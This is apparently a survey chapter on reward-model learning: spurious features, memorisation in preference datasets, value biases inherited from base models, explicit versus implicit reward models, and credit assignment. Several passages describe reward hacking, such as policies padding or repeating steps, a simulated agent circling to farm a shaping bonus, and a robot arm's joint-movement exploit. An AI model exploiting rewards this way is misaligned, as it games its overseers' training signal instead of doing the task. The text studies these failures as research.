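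Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew and found it in standard image datasets. The more images a linear classifier has to separate by the real feature alone, the larger its weights must be, probably because larger datasets contain more hard cases. Few images contradict the spurious feature, so fitting them takes only small weights. The solution with the smallest weights therefore uses the spurious feature for the majority and small adjustments for the exceptions. They also showed that without either kind of skew, linear classifiers don't use the spurious feature in the tasks they studied, where the real feature always determines the label. But if quality only partly predicts what people choose, length may give extra information about their choices, and then even the most accurate classifier would use it.

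Neural networks also differ from the linear case in how many features they use. A maximum-margin solution tends to combine all the useful features, because together they separate the classes more widely. But Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that networks can rely on the simplest feature alone.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training procedures to find simple models. Researchers had often used it to explain why large networks work well on new data. To study it, Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. In their artificial data, one feature separated the two classes at a single threshold. Each of the others had five bands that alternated between the classes, so using it took four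 thresholds. Either kind was enough to classify every example correctly.

To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled some features' values across the test examples and left the rest unchanged. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but stayed essentially the same when they shuffled all the complex features together. With images that stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or a truck, the network likewise relied only on the digit. In both cases, the network stayed confident even when everything except the simple feature pointed to the other class.

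In another version of the data, networks still relied on the simple feature even though it allowed at most 95% accuracy and the complex features allowed 100%. Training several networks and combining their predictions did not solve the problem, nor did adversarial training, which adds examples altered to fool the network.

These datasets are artificial, built so that the features are easy to define and separate. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations relied on such data because there was no general definition of a feature, and they analyze networks with one hidden layer rigorously. Reward models are far larger and start from a pretrained language model, so "simple" has to mean something different for them. For example, correctness may take a lot of computation to check, but a reward model can use it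 with little further training if the pretrained network already represents it clearly.

### Extractability

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) measured a feature's extractability, meaning how easily a classifier can learn to read the feature from a pretrained model. They used minimum description length, the number of bits needed to communicate whether the feature is present in each example to someone who has the model's representations. To estimate it, they trained a classifier on successively larger blocks of data and added up its loss on each new block. If the classifier becomes accurate after a few examples, the total is small and the feature is highly extractable. Two features that a classifier can eventually detect equally well may therefore differ greatly in extractability.

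They combined this with a measure of evidence, the share of training examples in which the spurious feature appears without the real one. In the quality-length example, the 5% of pairs that contradict length play a similar role. Their first test used sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2, which took about 0.4 thousand bits to communicate. The real feature varied:

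| Real feature | Description length (thousand bits) |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains the number 1 | 0.29 |
| It begins with a repeated number | 175.74 |
| It has the same number twice in a row somewhere | 242.20 |
| Its first and last numbers are the same | 397.64 |

A small network learned the first of these rules perfectly when only 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the spurious feature. It kept making mistakes on the last rule even when a large share of the examples contradicted the spurious feature.

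The researchers then fine-tuned pretrained language models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 combinations of a real grammatical rule and a spurious cue. One cue was length, where the grammatical sentences were longer. For each combination, they found the lowest rate of counterexamples at which the model became almost perfect. The easier the rule was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the rule was easier to extract than the cue, models learned it even from data in which the two always occurred together.

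Both models could learn all the real features to more than 99% accuracy when no spurious cue competed with them, so their mistakes reflected a preference rather than an inability. The result is still a correlation, because Lovering and colleagues did not test whether making a feature more extractable leads a model to use it more, though they suggest further training as a way to increase extractability. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar correlation for policies.

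This suggests that examples where the better answer is shorter can be enough to teach a reward model one kind of quality but not another. A few short, polite answers might teach it to reward politeness if its representation makes politeness easy to read, but the same number of short, correct proofs might not teach it to reward correctness.

### What reward models memorise

A large network can also memorise exceptions, which a model with two weights cannot do. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) measured this memorisation on two public datasets of human preferences, PRISM and COMMUNITY. PRISM contains about 58,000 pairs, with answers from 21 language models that users scored from 1 to 100. The part of COMMUNITY that the paper used has about 137,000 pairs, and a single model wrote all the answers.

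For each dataset, the researchers trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets, starting from a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They kept each user's pairs together, so that a model could not learn a held-out user's tastes from that person's other choices. A pair's counterfactual memorisation is the difference between two averages:

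$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{correct ranking}) \mid \text{trained on the pair}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{correct ranking}) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

If models trained on a pair give the person's choice an average probability of 0.95, and models not trained on it give 0.60, the pair's counterfactual memorisation is 0.35. A pair that every model ranks correctly, whether or not it was trained on that pair, scores close to zero, because a general rule is enough to rank it correctly.

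The researchers then trained a small network to predict each of these quantities from the differences between the two answers and from information about the users. They used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to estimate how much each group of features mattered. These are the average effects for four groups in PRISM:

| Group of features | Pairs seen in training | Held-out pairs | Counterfactual memorisation |
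|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| How much higher the user scored the chosen answer | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Behaviours such as complying or refusing | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

#### Easy pairs

Reward models ranked the pairs they were trained on more accurately when the user had scored the two answers further apart. This margin made much less difference on held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because an ideal reward model would use general rules for the obvious pairs and memorize only the difficult ones. In their explanation, the model can safely widen the gap between its own scores on clear-cut pairs, which lowers the total loss without improving its predictions for new pairs.

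The evidence for misallocation is weaker than it looks. For PRISM, the training loss included the user's margin. Earlier work had found that this improves performance on clearly separated pairs and worsens it on similar ones, so the loss may have produced part of the pattern. The loss for COMMUNITY had no margin term, yet the margin was again the strongest predictor. However, the researchers estimated that margin from how much different users agreed on the same prompt. When users make opposite choices between the same two answers, no reward model that sees only the text can rank the pair correctly for all of them, however much it memorises. Some of the apparent bias toward easy pairs may therefore come from disagreement that the model cannot fit.

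#### The model that wrote the answer

Memorisation in PRISM depended most on which language model wrote each answer. The reward models could infer this only from the style of the text. They consistently scored some language models higher than others, and their ranking nearly matched the users'. When a user rejected an answer from a generally preferred model, the reward models did much worse if they had not seen the pair in training, and only moderately worse if they had. They appear to have learned a general rule about which models' answers people like, and then memorised the exceptions. This resembles the solution in the linear case that uses the spurious feature for the majority of examples and small adjustments for the rest.

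A rule that scores answers by which language model wrote them is partly valid, because better models write better answers on average. The rule stops being useful when all the answers come from the same model, as they do when developers train a policy. When the same model wrote both answers in a PRISM pair, the reward models' performance fell substantially, especially on pairs they had trained on.

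COMMUNITY has no differences in authorship, but the reward models picked up another trace of how its creators had collected it. The models had to memorise pairs from users with at most a secondary education, and did markedly worse on held-out pairs from these users. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed. Unlike other users, however, nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education.

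#### Length and refusals

Length affected how the reward models ranked held-out pairs more than how they ranked pairs they had trained on. They usually ranked a pair correctly without having seen it if the chosen answer was longer or more complex, but tended to need to memorise pairs where it was shorter. The most heavily memorised pairs often had a very brief chosen answer, sometimes a single word. The models also ranked compliant answers above refusals by default, and had to memorise the cases where people preferred the refusal.

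In the linear example, longer training eventually made the model rank the exceptions by their quality, but these reward models learned many of the exceptions without learning a rule that carried over to new pairs. Accuracy on held-out data was highest after one pass through the training data, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for COMMUNITY. The researchers took all their measurements after the third pass, when accuracy had dropped to 63% and 69%. They trained this long to make memorisation visible, so a reward model that developers stop after one pass has probably memorised less. It may still rely on length just as much, because length gained most of its credit in the first few steps of the linear example.

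Verhoeven and colleagues held out each pair only five times, so their estimates for individual pairs are noisy. The Shapley values describe associations, not causes. A smaller set of runs with a three-billion-parameter model gave closely matching results. No one has yet tested whether much larger reward models memorise the same kinds of pairs.

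## What the base model and the architecture contribute

The pretrained network a reward model starts from affects how easily it can use a feature, so the choice of base model can influence which features get credit before training on comparisons begins. The formula that turns the network's output into a score can do the same. Researchers have studied each by training reward models on the same comparisons and changing only the base model or only the formula.

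### Inherited values in finished reward models

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. To find out what a reward model rewards, the method scores every token in the model's vocabulary as a response to a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They applied it to ten leading reward models built on Llama, Meta's family of language models, or Gemma, Google's. The same developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data, but the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". The choice of base model explained 27% of the variance in how differently the reward models ranked tokens.

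In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) then tested whether this was part of a consistent difference in values. They used a validated psychological dictionary for two broad dimensions of human values. Agency concerns individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion concerns relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". To limit the computation, they scored only the dictionary's nouns, but they used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, with small changes in wording.

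When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The reversal is evidence that the scores reflect something about values, because a model that simply gave certain words high scores would do so for both prompts.

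The effect was moderate, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If the results followed normal curves, a random result from the group with the higher average would exceed one from the other group about 61% of the time.

The difference is also relative, because both Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, and the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

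A second dictionary, covering five moral foundations, gave less clear results. With positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed with negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference had the same direction with both kinds of prompt, so it may not reflect a difference in values.

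The ten models differ in size and training method as well as base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama-based models has more than eight billion. This comparison alone therefore cannot show that the base model caused the difference.

### The reward implied by two language models

If reward models inherit the difference, it should already be present in the language models. Christian and colleagues checked this with the smallest Gemma 2 model and a Llama 3.2 model of similar size, using 82 nouns in both vocabularies. For positive prompts, Llama ranked agency words higher by probability and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and for negative prompts the pattern reversed. The versions without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, showed the same pattern. The difference therefore goes back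 to pretraining, although the experiment doesn't show what in pretraining produced it.

They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. Solving the earlier formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with model 1 as the reference policy and model 2 as the optimal one, gives the reward

$$r_{1\to 2}(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

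where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. If both language models give every response some probability, this is the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2 through ideal training. It doesn't matter whether anyone actually trained one from the other. With Gemma as model 1 and Llama as model 2, the words with the highest implicit reward are those that Llama favours most relative to Gemma.

Used directly, the formula gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 10% and Llama gives it 40%. The log-ratio is 1.39. A meaningless fragment with a probability of one in 10¹⁴ under Gemma and one in 10⁹ under Llama has a log-ratio of 11.5, so it would rank far above "Freedom". Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

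$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the token's probabilities under models 1 and 2, and MWLR stands for mixture-weighted log-ratio. In the invented example, "Freedom" scores about 0.35 and the fragment scores almost zero.

To test the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer the positive prompts with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original on held-out prompts, the measure ranked those ten words highest.

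In a comparison of the real Gemma and Llama models on the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 shared tokens. "Love" scored second-lowest, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion parameters) with Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion).

The gap between the two words generally grew with model size. This doesn't necessarily mean that larger models differ more in their values. The measure is weighted by probability, so the gap would also grow if larger models put more of their probability on a single answer.

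### Training from different base models

To isolate the base model's effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 (three billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (two billion), with the same Bradley-Terry loss, settings and data. The two datasets were Skywork, with about 77,000 preference pairs, and Unified Feedback, from which they took subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and ran a full token search on the saved versions.

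On Skywork, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four saved versions, then stopped narrowing. The ranks of agency and communion words settled about a third of the way through training.

Training moved the two models' scores closer together. The Gemma-based model began to score agency words such as "choice" higher and communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower. The Llama-based model began to score "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" and "decision" lower. The comparisons evidently contained some information about these words, but not enough to bring the models to the same ranking. This may be partly because a pair that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin stops contributing to training, even if its scores for other answers are wrong.

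Reducing the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs or more in the runs on different amounts of data, while the choice of dataset mattered little. Runs with more data also trained for more steps, because every run went through its data twice. But the ranks in the Skywork run had settled early, so the extra steps alone probably don't explain why the difference shrank.

The figure of 100,000 is not a general threshold. It comes from a small number of runs, two base models and two dimensions of value. Christian and colleagues found two cases where the gap persisted:

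- They trained a third reward model from Qwen 2.5, a language model from Alibaba. It favoured communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on Skywork, and it remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.
- They also examined existing Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, called generalizable reward models, whose developers had used more than 630,000 pairs. These still differed strikingly. However, their training included an extra term that preserves the network's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved more of the base model's values.

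The researchers' own runs used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the parameters might weaken the base model's influence further.

Christian and colleagues point to a similar result for policies in concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues, who tracked how language models trade off different values during RLHF. They found that differences between base models were largest at the start and narrowed but did not disappear.

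### Limits of one-word answers

Few important questions have one-word answers, and one-word responses are probably also rare in preference data. If so, the comparisons provide little evidence about how to score them, and the base model may influence their scores more than those of ordinary responses.

Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends to longer answers. In the earlier paper, Christian and colleagues used a search method from jailbreak research to find high-scoring answers of several lengths, including two and nine tokens, and saw the same qualitative patterns. These answers are much shorter than a typical chatbot response, though, and a search for extreme scores may find text that no policy would produce.

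The experiments also don't show which base model gives the better reward model. When two models trained on the same comparisons disagree about "Love" and "Freedom", at least one differs from what the judges would have chosen, but the judges were not asked. The researchers expect the differences to carry over to language models optimised against these rewards, but they measured the scores and not the resulting policies.

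*One Bias After Another* (2026) examined a related influence using completions, not only single words. It measured whether a reward model scores responses higher or lower when they are more typical of a particular language model than of others. This sensitivity explained about 1% of the variance in reward ranks on average and 4–16% for individual models. It could come from the preference data as well as from the base model, since the data often contain responses written by language models. The paper also cites earlier work in which RLHF worked better when the reward model and the policy shared a base model, and suggests that sensitivity to style may be part of the reason.

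### Explicit and implicit reward models

The second influence is how a reward model computes its score. An explicit reward model, the ordinary kind, computes it as $\langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$. An implicit reward model, the kind DPO defines, uses the log-ratio formula above, with the language model before training as model 1 and the trained one as model 2.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that implicit reward models consistently ranked responses less accurately than explicit ones, in experiments on models with two to seven billion parameters. Razin and colleagues later looked for the cause by working out how one training step changes the score of a response that was not in the training data.

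To keep the mathematics simple, they assumed that the network's representations stay fixed and only the last layer changes. For a comparison between a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, gradient descent adds $\eta(1-p)(h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l})$ to the weights $u$ of an explicit model, where $\eta$ is again the step size and $p$ the predicted probability of the person's choice. The score of a new response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ then changes by

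$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(x', y') = \eta\,(1-p)\,\big\langle h_{x',y'},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big\rangle$$

The wording of a new response affects its score only through the network's representation of it. If the network represents "sure" and "yes" similarly, training on a comparison that "yes" wins also raises the score of "sure".

This also suggests one way for a base model's values to reach a reward model. If the base model represents "love" as similar to the answers that people preferred, the reward model scores "love" higher even if the word never appears in the comparisons. No one has tested whether this explains the difference between Llama and Gemma, and Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

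For an implicit model, consider responses of a single token. The last layer has a separate row of weights $U_y$ for every token $y$, and the log-probability is

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \langle U_y, h_x \rangle - \log \sum_{v} e^{\langle U_v, h_x \rangle}$$

The representation $h_x$ now depends only on the prompt. A training step adds a multiple of $h_x$ to the row for the preferred token, subtracts the same multiple from the row for the rejected token, and leaves every other row unchanged. The scores of other tokens change only because the probabilities must sum to one.

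An invented example shows the difference. People prefer "yes" to "no", and the training data contain neither "sure" nor "never". For the explicit model, let the representations be (1, 0) for "yes", (−1, 0) for "no", (0.9, 0.4) for "sure" and (−0.8, 0.6) for "never", so that the first number roughly measures agreement. For the implicit model, let the starting probabilities be 50%, 10%, 30% and 10%, in the same order. One step on the comparison changes the scores as follows, with each column in its own units:

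| Response | Role in training | Change under the explicit model | Change under the implicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | Preferred | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| no | Rejected | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| sure | Absent | +1.8 | −0.4 |
| never | Absent | −1.6 | −0.4 |

The explicit model now scores "sure" above "never". The implicit model has lowered both scores by the same amount, so they remain tied. Razin and colleagues prove that, with fixed representations and single-token responses, an implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% throughout training, however well the network represents their meaning. An explicit model trained for long enough correctly ranks at least the pairs that the maximum-margin solution for its training data ranks correctly.

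With longer responses, the implicit model can do worse than chance. The change in a new response's score is then a sum over every pairing of a token $a$ in that response with a token $b$ in one of the training responses. Each pairing contributes the similarity between the texts that precede the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - \pi(a \mid \text{context of } b) - \pi(b \mid \text{context of } a) + \sum_v \pi(v \mid \text{context of } a)\,\pi(v \mid \text{context of } b)$$

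The first term is one if the tokens are the same and zero otherwise. The sum adds the pairings with the preferred response and subtracts those with the rejected one. If both contexts have the probabilities from the example, $\rho$ is 0.36 when both tokens are "yes", but −0.44 when one is "yes" and the other is "sure". $\rho$ tends to be negative for two different words that are both likely in the same place, as synonyms often are. Training can therefore lower the score of a preferred response's paraphrase and raise the score of a rejected response's paraphrase.

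### Paraphrases, translations and new domains

Razin and colleagues tested this prediction while training all the parameters. In a simple experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses expressed agreement, for example "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement, for example "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers substituted paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly.

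A score this far below chance means the implicit models had learned something that favoured the wrong answers. The choice of wording may have contributed, since both paraphrased agreements begin with "My", which in the training data began two of the four disagreements and none of the agreements. An implicit model that had learned to penalise that opening would make exactly these mistakes. That would still be reliance on particular words, but other paraphrases might give a less extreme result.

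The researchers then used ordinary preference data. They trained reward models from six language models with one to eight billion parameters, either on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat responses, or on 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions from RewardMATH. For one set of tests, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase or translate the chat responses. They also tested generative reward models, which answer whether a response is good and use the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. The table gives the average accuracy of each type:

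| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 66.7% |
| Chat | Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 66.0% |
| Chat | Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 67.2% |
| Chat | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 49.7% |
| Chat | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 56.5% |
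| Chat | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| Mathematics | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% | 91.8% |
| Mathematics | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% | 64.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat, original wording | 48.7% | 47.5% | 54.0% |

The explicit models ranked paraphrased and translated chat responses more accurately than the implicit ones, but they were already ahead on the original wording, and their accuracy fell at least as much. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by between six and seven percentage points for both kinds, while translation into French lowered it by 10.7 points for the explicit models and 3.0 for the implicit ones. Razin and colleagues attribute the initial gap to rewording too, because even ordinary test responses express familiar kinds of content in new words. Their explanation fits the chat results, but these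 results don't show that rewording harms implicit models more.

After training on mathematics, the explicit and implicit models were equally accurate on held-out pairs from RewardMATH. On mathematical solutions from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, the explicit models reached 98.8% accuracy, while the implicit models were close to chance. Razin and colleagues treat the shift between benchmarks as a change in wording within the same subject, but the benchmarks may also differ in other ways.

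The ranking reversed when the subject changed. After training on chat, the implicit models were 22 points more accurate than the explicit ones on RewardBench mathematics and about 8 points more accurate on code. These implicit models even ranked the mathematics pairs more accurately than the implicit models trained on mathematics. The theory explains why explicit models lose their advantage when the new responses have little in common with the training data, but not why implicit models should do better. Razin and colleagues say other factors probably affect how the two kinds generalise, and leave them to future work.

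Like implicit models, generative models take their score from token probabilities, but they mostly behaved like explicit models, which helps to locate the cause. A generative model always scores the token "Yes", so the words of the response affect the score mainly through the network's representation. An implicit model adds up the log-probabilities of the response's own words, which ties its score more closely to them.

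All the models in these experiments ranked more than 99% of their training pairs correctly, so the differences don't come from a failure to fit the data. But the experiments used far fewer comparisons than the 77,000 in Skywork. Larger datasets would contain more ways of expressing the same content and might reduce the implicit models' disadvantage.

### Whether an implicit model must learn to generate

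Another explanation for the gap is that implicit models have a harder task. Raising the implicit reward of a correct answer means raising the probability that the language model writes it. For many problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one, so a model that has to learn both might check less accurately than one that only has to check.

Razin and colleagues show that this argument fails because the implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on how high it is. Suppose the original language model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer to some problem. If we multiply the probability of every correct answer by e⁵ (about 148) and rescale all the probabilities to sum to one, every correct answer has an implicit reward exactly 5β higher than every incorrect one. The reward model then ranks every such pair correctly, but the language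 model's chance of writing a correct answer is still less than one in six million.

They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds such routes quickly in all large networks. Each prompt described a network of ten points, with a valid route as the preferred response and an invalid route as the rejected one. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 such examples and tested them on 200 more. The explicit model ranked 98.0% of the test pairs correctly and the implicit model 99.3%. When asked to produce a route for each network in the training and test data, the implicit model produced no valid routes.

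The implicit model learned to rank answers without learning to generate them, which suggests that ranking doesn't depend on generation. This removes the main reason to expect implicit models to do worse on problems where checking is easier than solving, but the experiment doesn't show what limits them on chat data.

Two other differences between explicit and implicit models did not explain the gap. An explicit model uses only the representation of the complete response, while an implicit model also depends on representations of partial responses. An implicit model also subtracts the response's log-probability under the original language model. The pattern stayed the same when Razin and colleagues trained explicit models on the average representation across the whole response, and when they trained implicit models without the subtraction.

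The result concerns how accurately reward models rank responses, not how good the resulting policies are. A policy trained with DPO has to generate good answers, and the difficulty of doing so may still help explain why DPO often performs worse than training a separate reward model and optimising a policy against it.

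## Which steps of an episode receive the credit

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and a robot moves in many small steps, but a person usually judges only the finished episode. If the episode's score is the sum of its step rewards, the judgement constrains only that sum.

Suppose a solution to a mathematics problem has three steps: it sets up an equation, solves it and states the answer. The total reward is 1. The step rewards could be (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) or (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and all three fit. They disagree once the same steps occur in other episodes:

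| New episode | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer with no working | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Sets up and solves the equation, but gives no answer | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Sets up the equation three times and stops | 0 | 3 | 1 |

A policy trained on the first reward can skip the working without losing reward. A policy trained on the second can gain reward by repeating the equation, and one trained on the third can gain it by adding steps of any kind. Comparisons that include such episodes could distinguish the three rewards, but the data may not contain such comparisons, as with correlated features.

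These failures occur only when step rewards carry over unchanged to new episodes. Some methods instead score each finished episode as a whole, then divide that score among its steps. The division affects how the policy learns, but not the episode's total score.

### One score at the end

In RLHF, developers usually give the whole score at the last token, which *RED* (2024) writes as

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T \\ R(x, y) & t = T \end{cases}$$

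where $T$ is the last step.

Policy-gradient methods credit each action with all the reward from that point on, and make the action more probable in proportion to that credit. With rewards of (0, 0, 1), all three steps of the solution therefore get a credit of 1, so the policy does not learn that only the last step matters. With (1, 0, 0) the credits would be 1, 0 and 0, and with equal shares they would be 1, 2/3 and 1/3.

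A useless sentence in a good answer thus gets as much credit as the sentence that solved the problem. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that this still works because good actions get more credit on average, though the estimates are noisy. Many developers reduce the noise with a critic, a network that estimates the expected final reward from the episode so far. An action then gets credit if the estimate rises after it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses no critic and credits each response by comparing its outcome with those of other responses to the same prompt.

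### A reward summed over steps

In the robot experiments by Christiano and colleagues and by Tien and colleagues, the reward model scored each state and action, and an episode's score was the sum. Because each step counts once in that sum, a comparison pushes up the scores of all steps in the preferred episode equally and pushes down those in the rejected one equally. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) objects to using this method for language model reasoning, because the correct steps before a mistake get the same push as the mistake.

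Only the features of the steps, and how those features vary across episodes, can then separate good steps from bad ones. Summing also favours cues that are available at every step. A cue worth 0.05 at each of 200 steps adds as much as a single event worth 10. In the Itch Scratching task of Tien and colleagues, the learned reward gave too much weight to the movement of two joints. The trained robot turned the last section of its arm in a circle while trying to keep the tool near the itch. Joint movement may have received too much weight partly because a robot can move its joints at every step but completes a scratch at only some of them.

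### Potential-based shaping

Developers sometimes add rewards for progress so that a policy gets feedback before the final result, but these rewards can change which behaviour is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a bicycle that receives −1 for every move and 100 at the goal. If each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3, a move forward gives 2 in total and a move back gives −1. Riding forward and back then gains 1 each time, without limit, so the bicycle gets more reward if it never reaches the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this in a 1998 simulation, where they rewarded driving towards the goal but did not penalise driving away. The agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

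Potential shaping, described earlier, fixes this by subtracting the bonus when the bicycle moves back. It assigns each position a potential $\Phi$, here 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move. Going forward and back now gives a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and that any other added reward may change them unless more is known about the environment.

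The proof uses $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. This equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides and rearranging gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

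The same relation holds for the shaped reward, with $Q^* - \Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Without discounting, the potential should be zero at the end of the episode.

If the potential is 0 at the start and 1, 1 and 0 after the three steps, adding the change in potential at each step turns rewards of (0, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 0). If the policy then makes a mistake in the second step, the potential falls to 0 and the rewards become (1, −1, 0), so the penalty cancels the early reward. The (1, 0, 0) reward in the opening table had no such penalty, which is why repeating the equation earned more reward.

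An ideal potential is the expected future reward under optimal behaviour. With it, each step's shaped reward immediately shows whether that step improved or worsened the expected outcome. Nobody knows this potential in advance for a realistic task, so it has to be estimated by learning.

### Redistribution by a return predictor

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a recurrent network on completed episodes and their returns (total rewards) to predict the return at every step. Each step receives the change in the prediction, and a final correction covers any difference between the last prediction and the true return. For example, if the network predicts 0.7 after the equation, 0.7 after the algebra and 0.9 after the answer, and the true return is 1, the steps receive 0.7, 0 and 0.2, and the correction is 0.1.

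Potential-based shaping adds to the original reward, so the delayed reward remains, whereas RUDDER replaces the original reward. With an ideal predictor, the expected future reward is then zero at every step, so the learner can compare actions by their average immediate reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the optimal policies stay the same because every episode keeps its expected total reward.

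One test of RUDDER was a grid task with 20 moves, of which only the first two matter. Going up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other opening gives 50. RUDDER learned this task much faster than shaping methods with three different potentials. Its advantage was smaller on 52 Atari games, where it learned faster than the baseline on 32 and reached higher final scores on 29. The gains were clearest on games with long delays, and the researchers selected four of these for a separate comparison.

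The method credits steps where the prediction changes, and these need not be the steps that caused the result. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a problem they call explaining away. If a later state contains a record of what earlier steps achieved, the network can predict the return from that state alone, and the earlier steps get no credit. In the mathematics example, a network that used only the stated answer would give the last step all the credit. To prevent this, they give the network the differences between successive steps as input. Prediction errors can also create rewards where nothing relevant happened. A confident phrase that often precedes a correct answer could raise the prediction and so receive a reward. If the answer is wrong, later steps lose that amount, but a learner that uses only immediate rewards would not attribute the loss to the phrase.

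### Redistribution by attention

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun et al., 2024) divides the reward model's score among the tokens of the response without training another network. A reward model built on a transformer computes attention weights, which set how much each token contributes to the representation of another. The method takes the final token's weights in the last layer, averages them over the attention heads, and rescales them to sum to one. Each token of the response then receives a share of the score equal to its weight.

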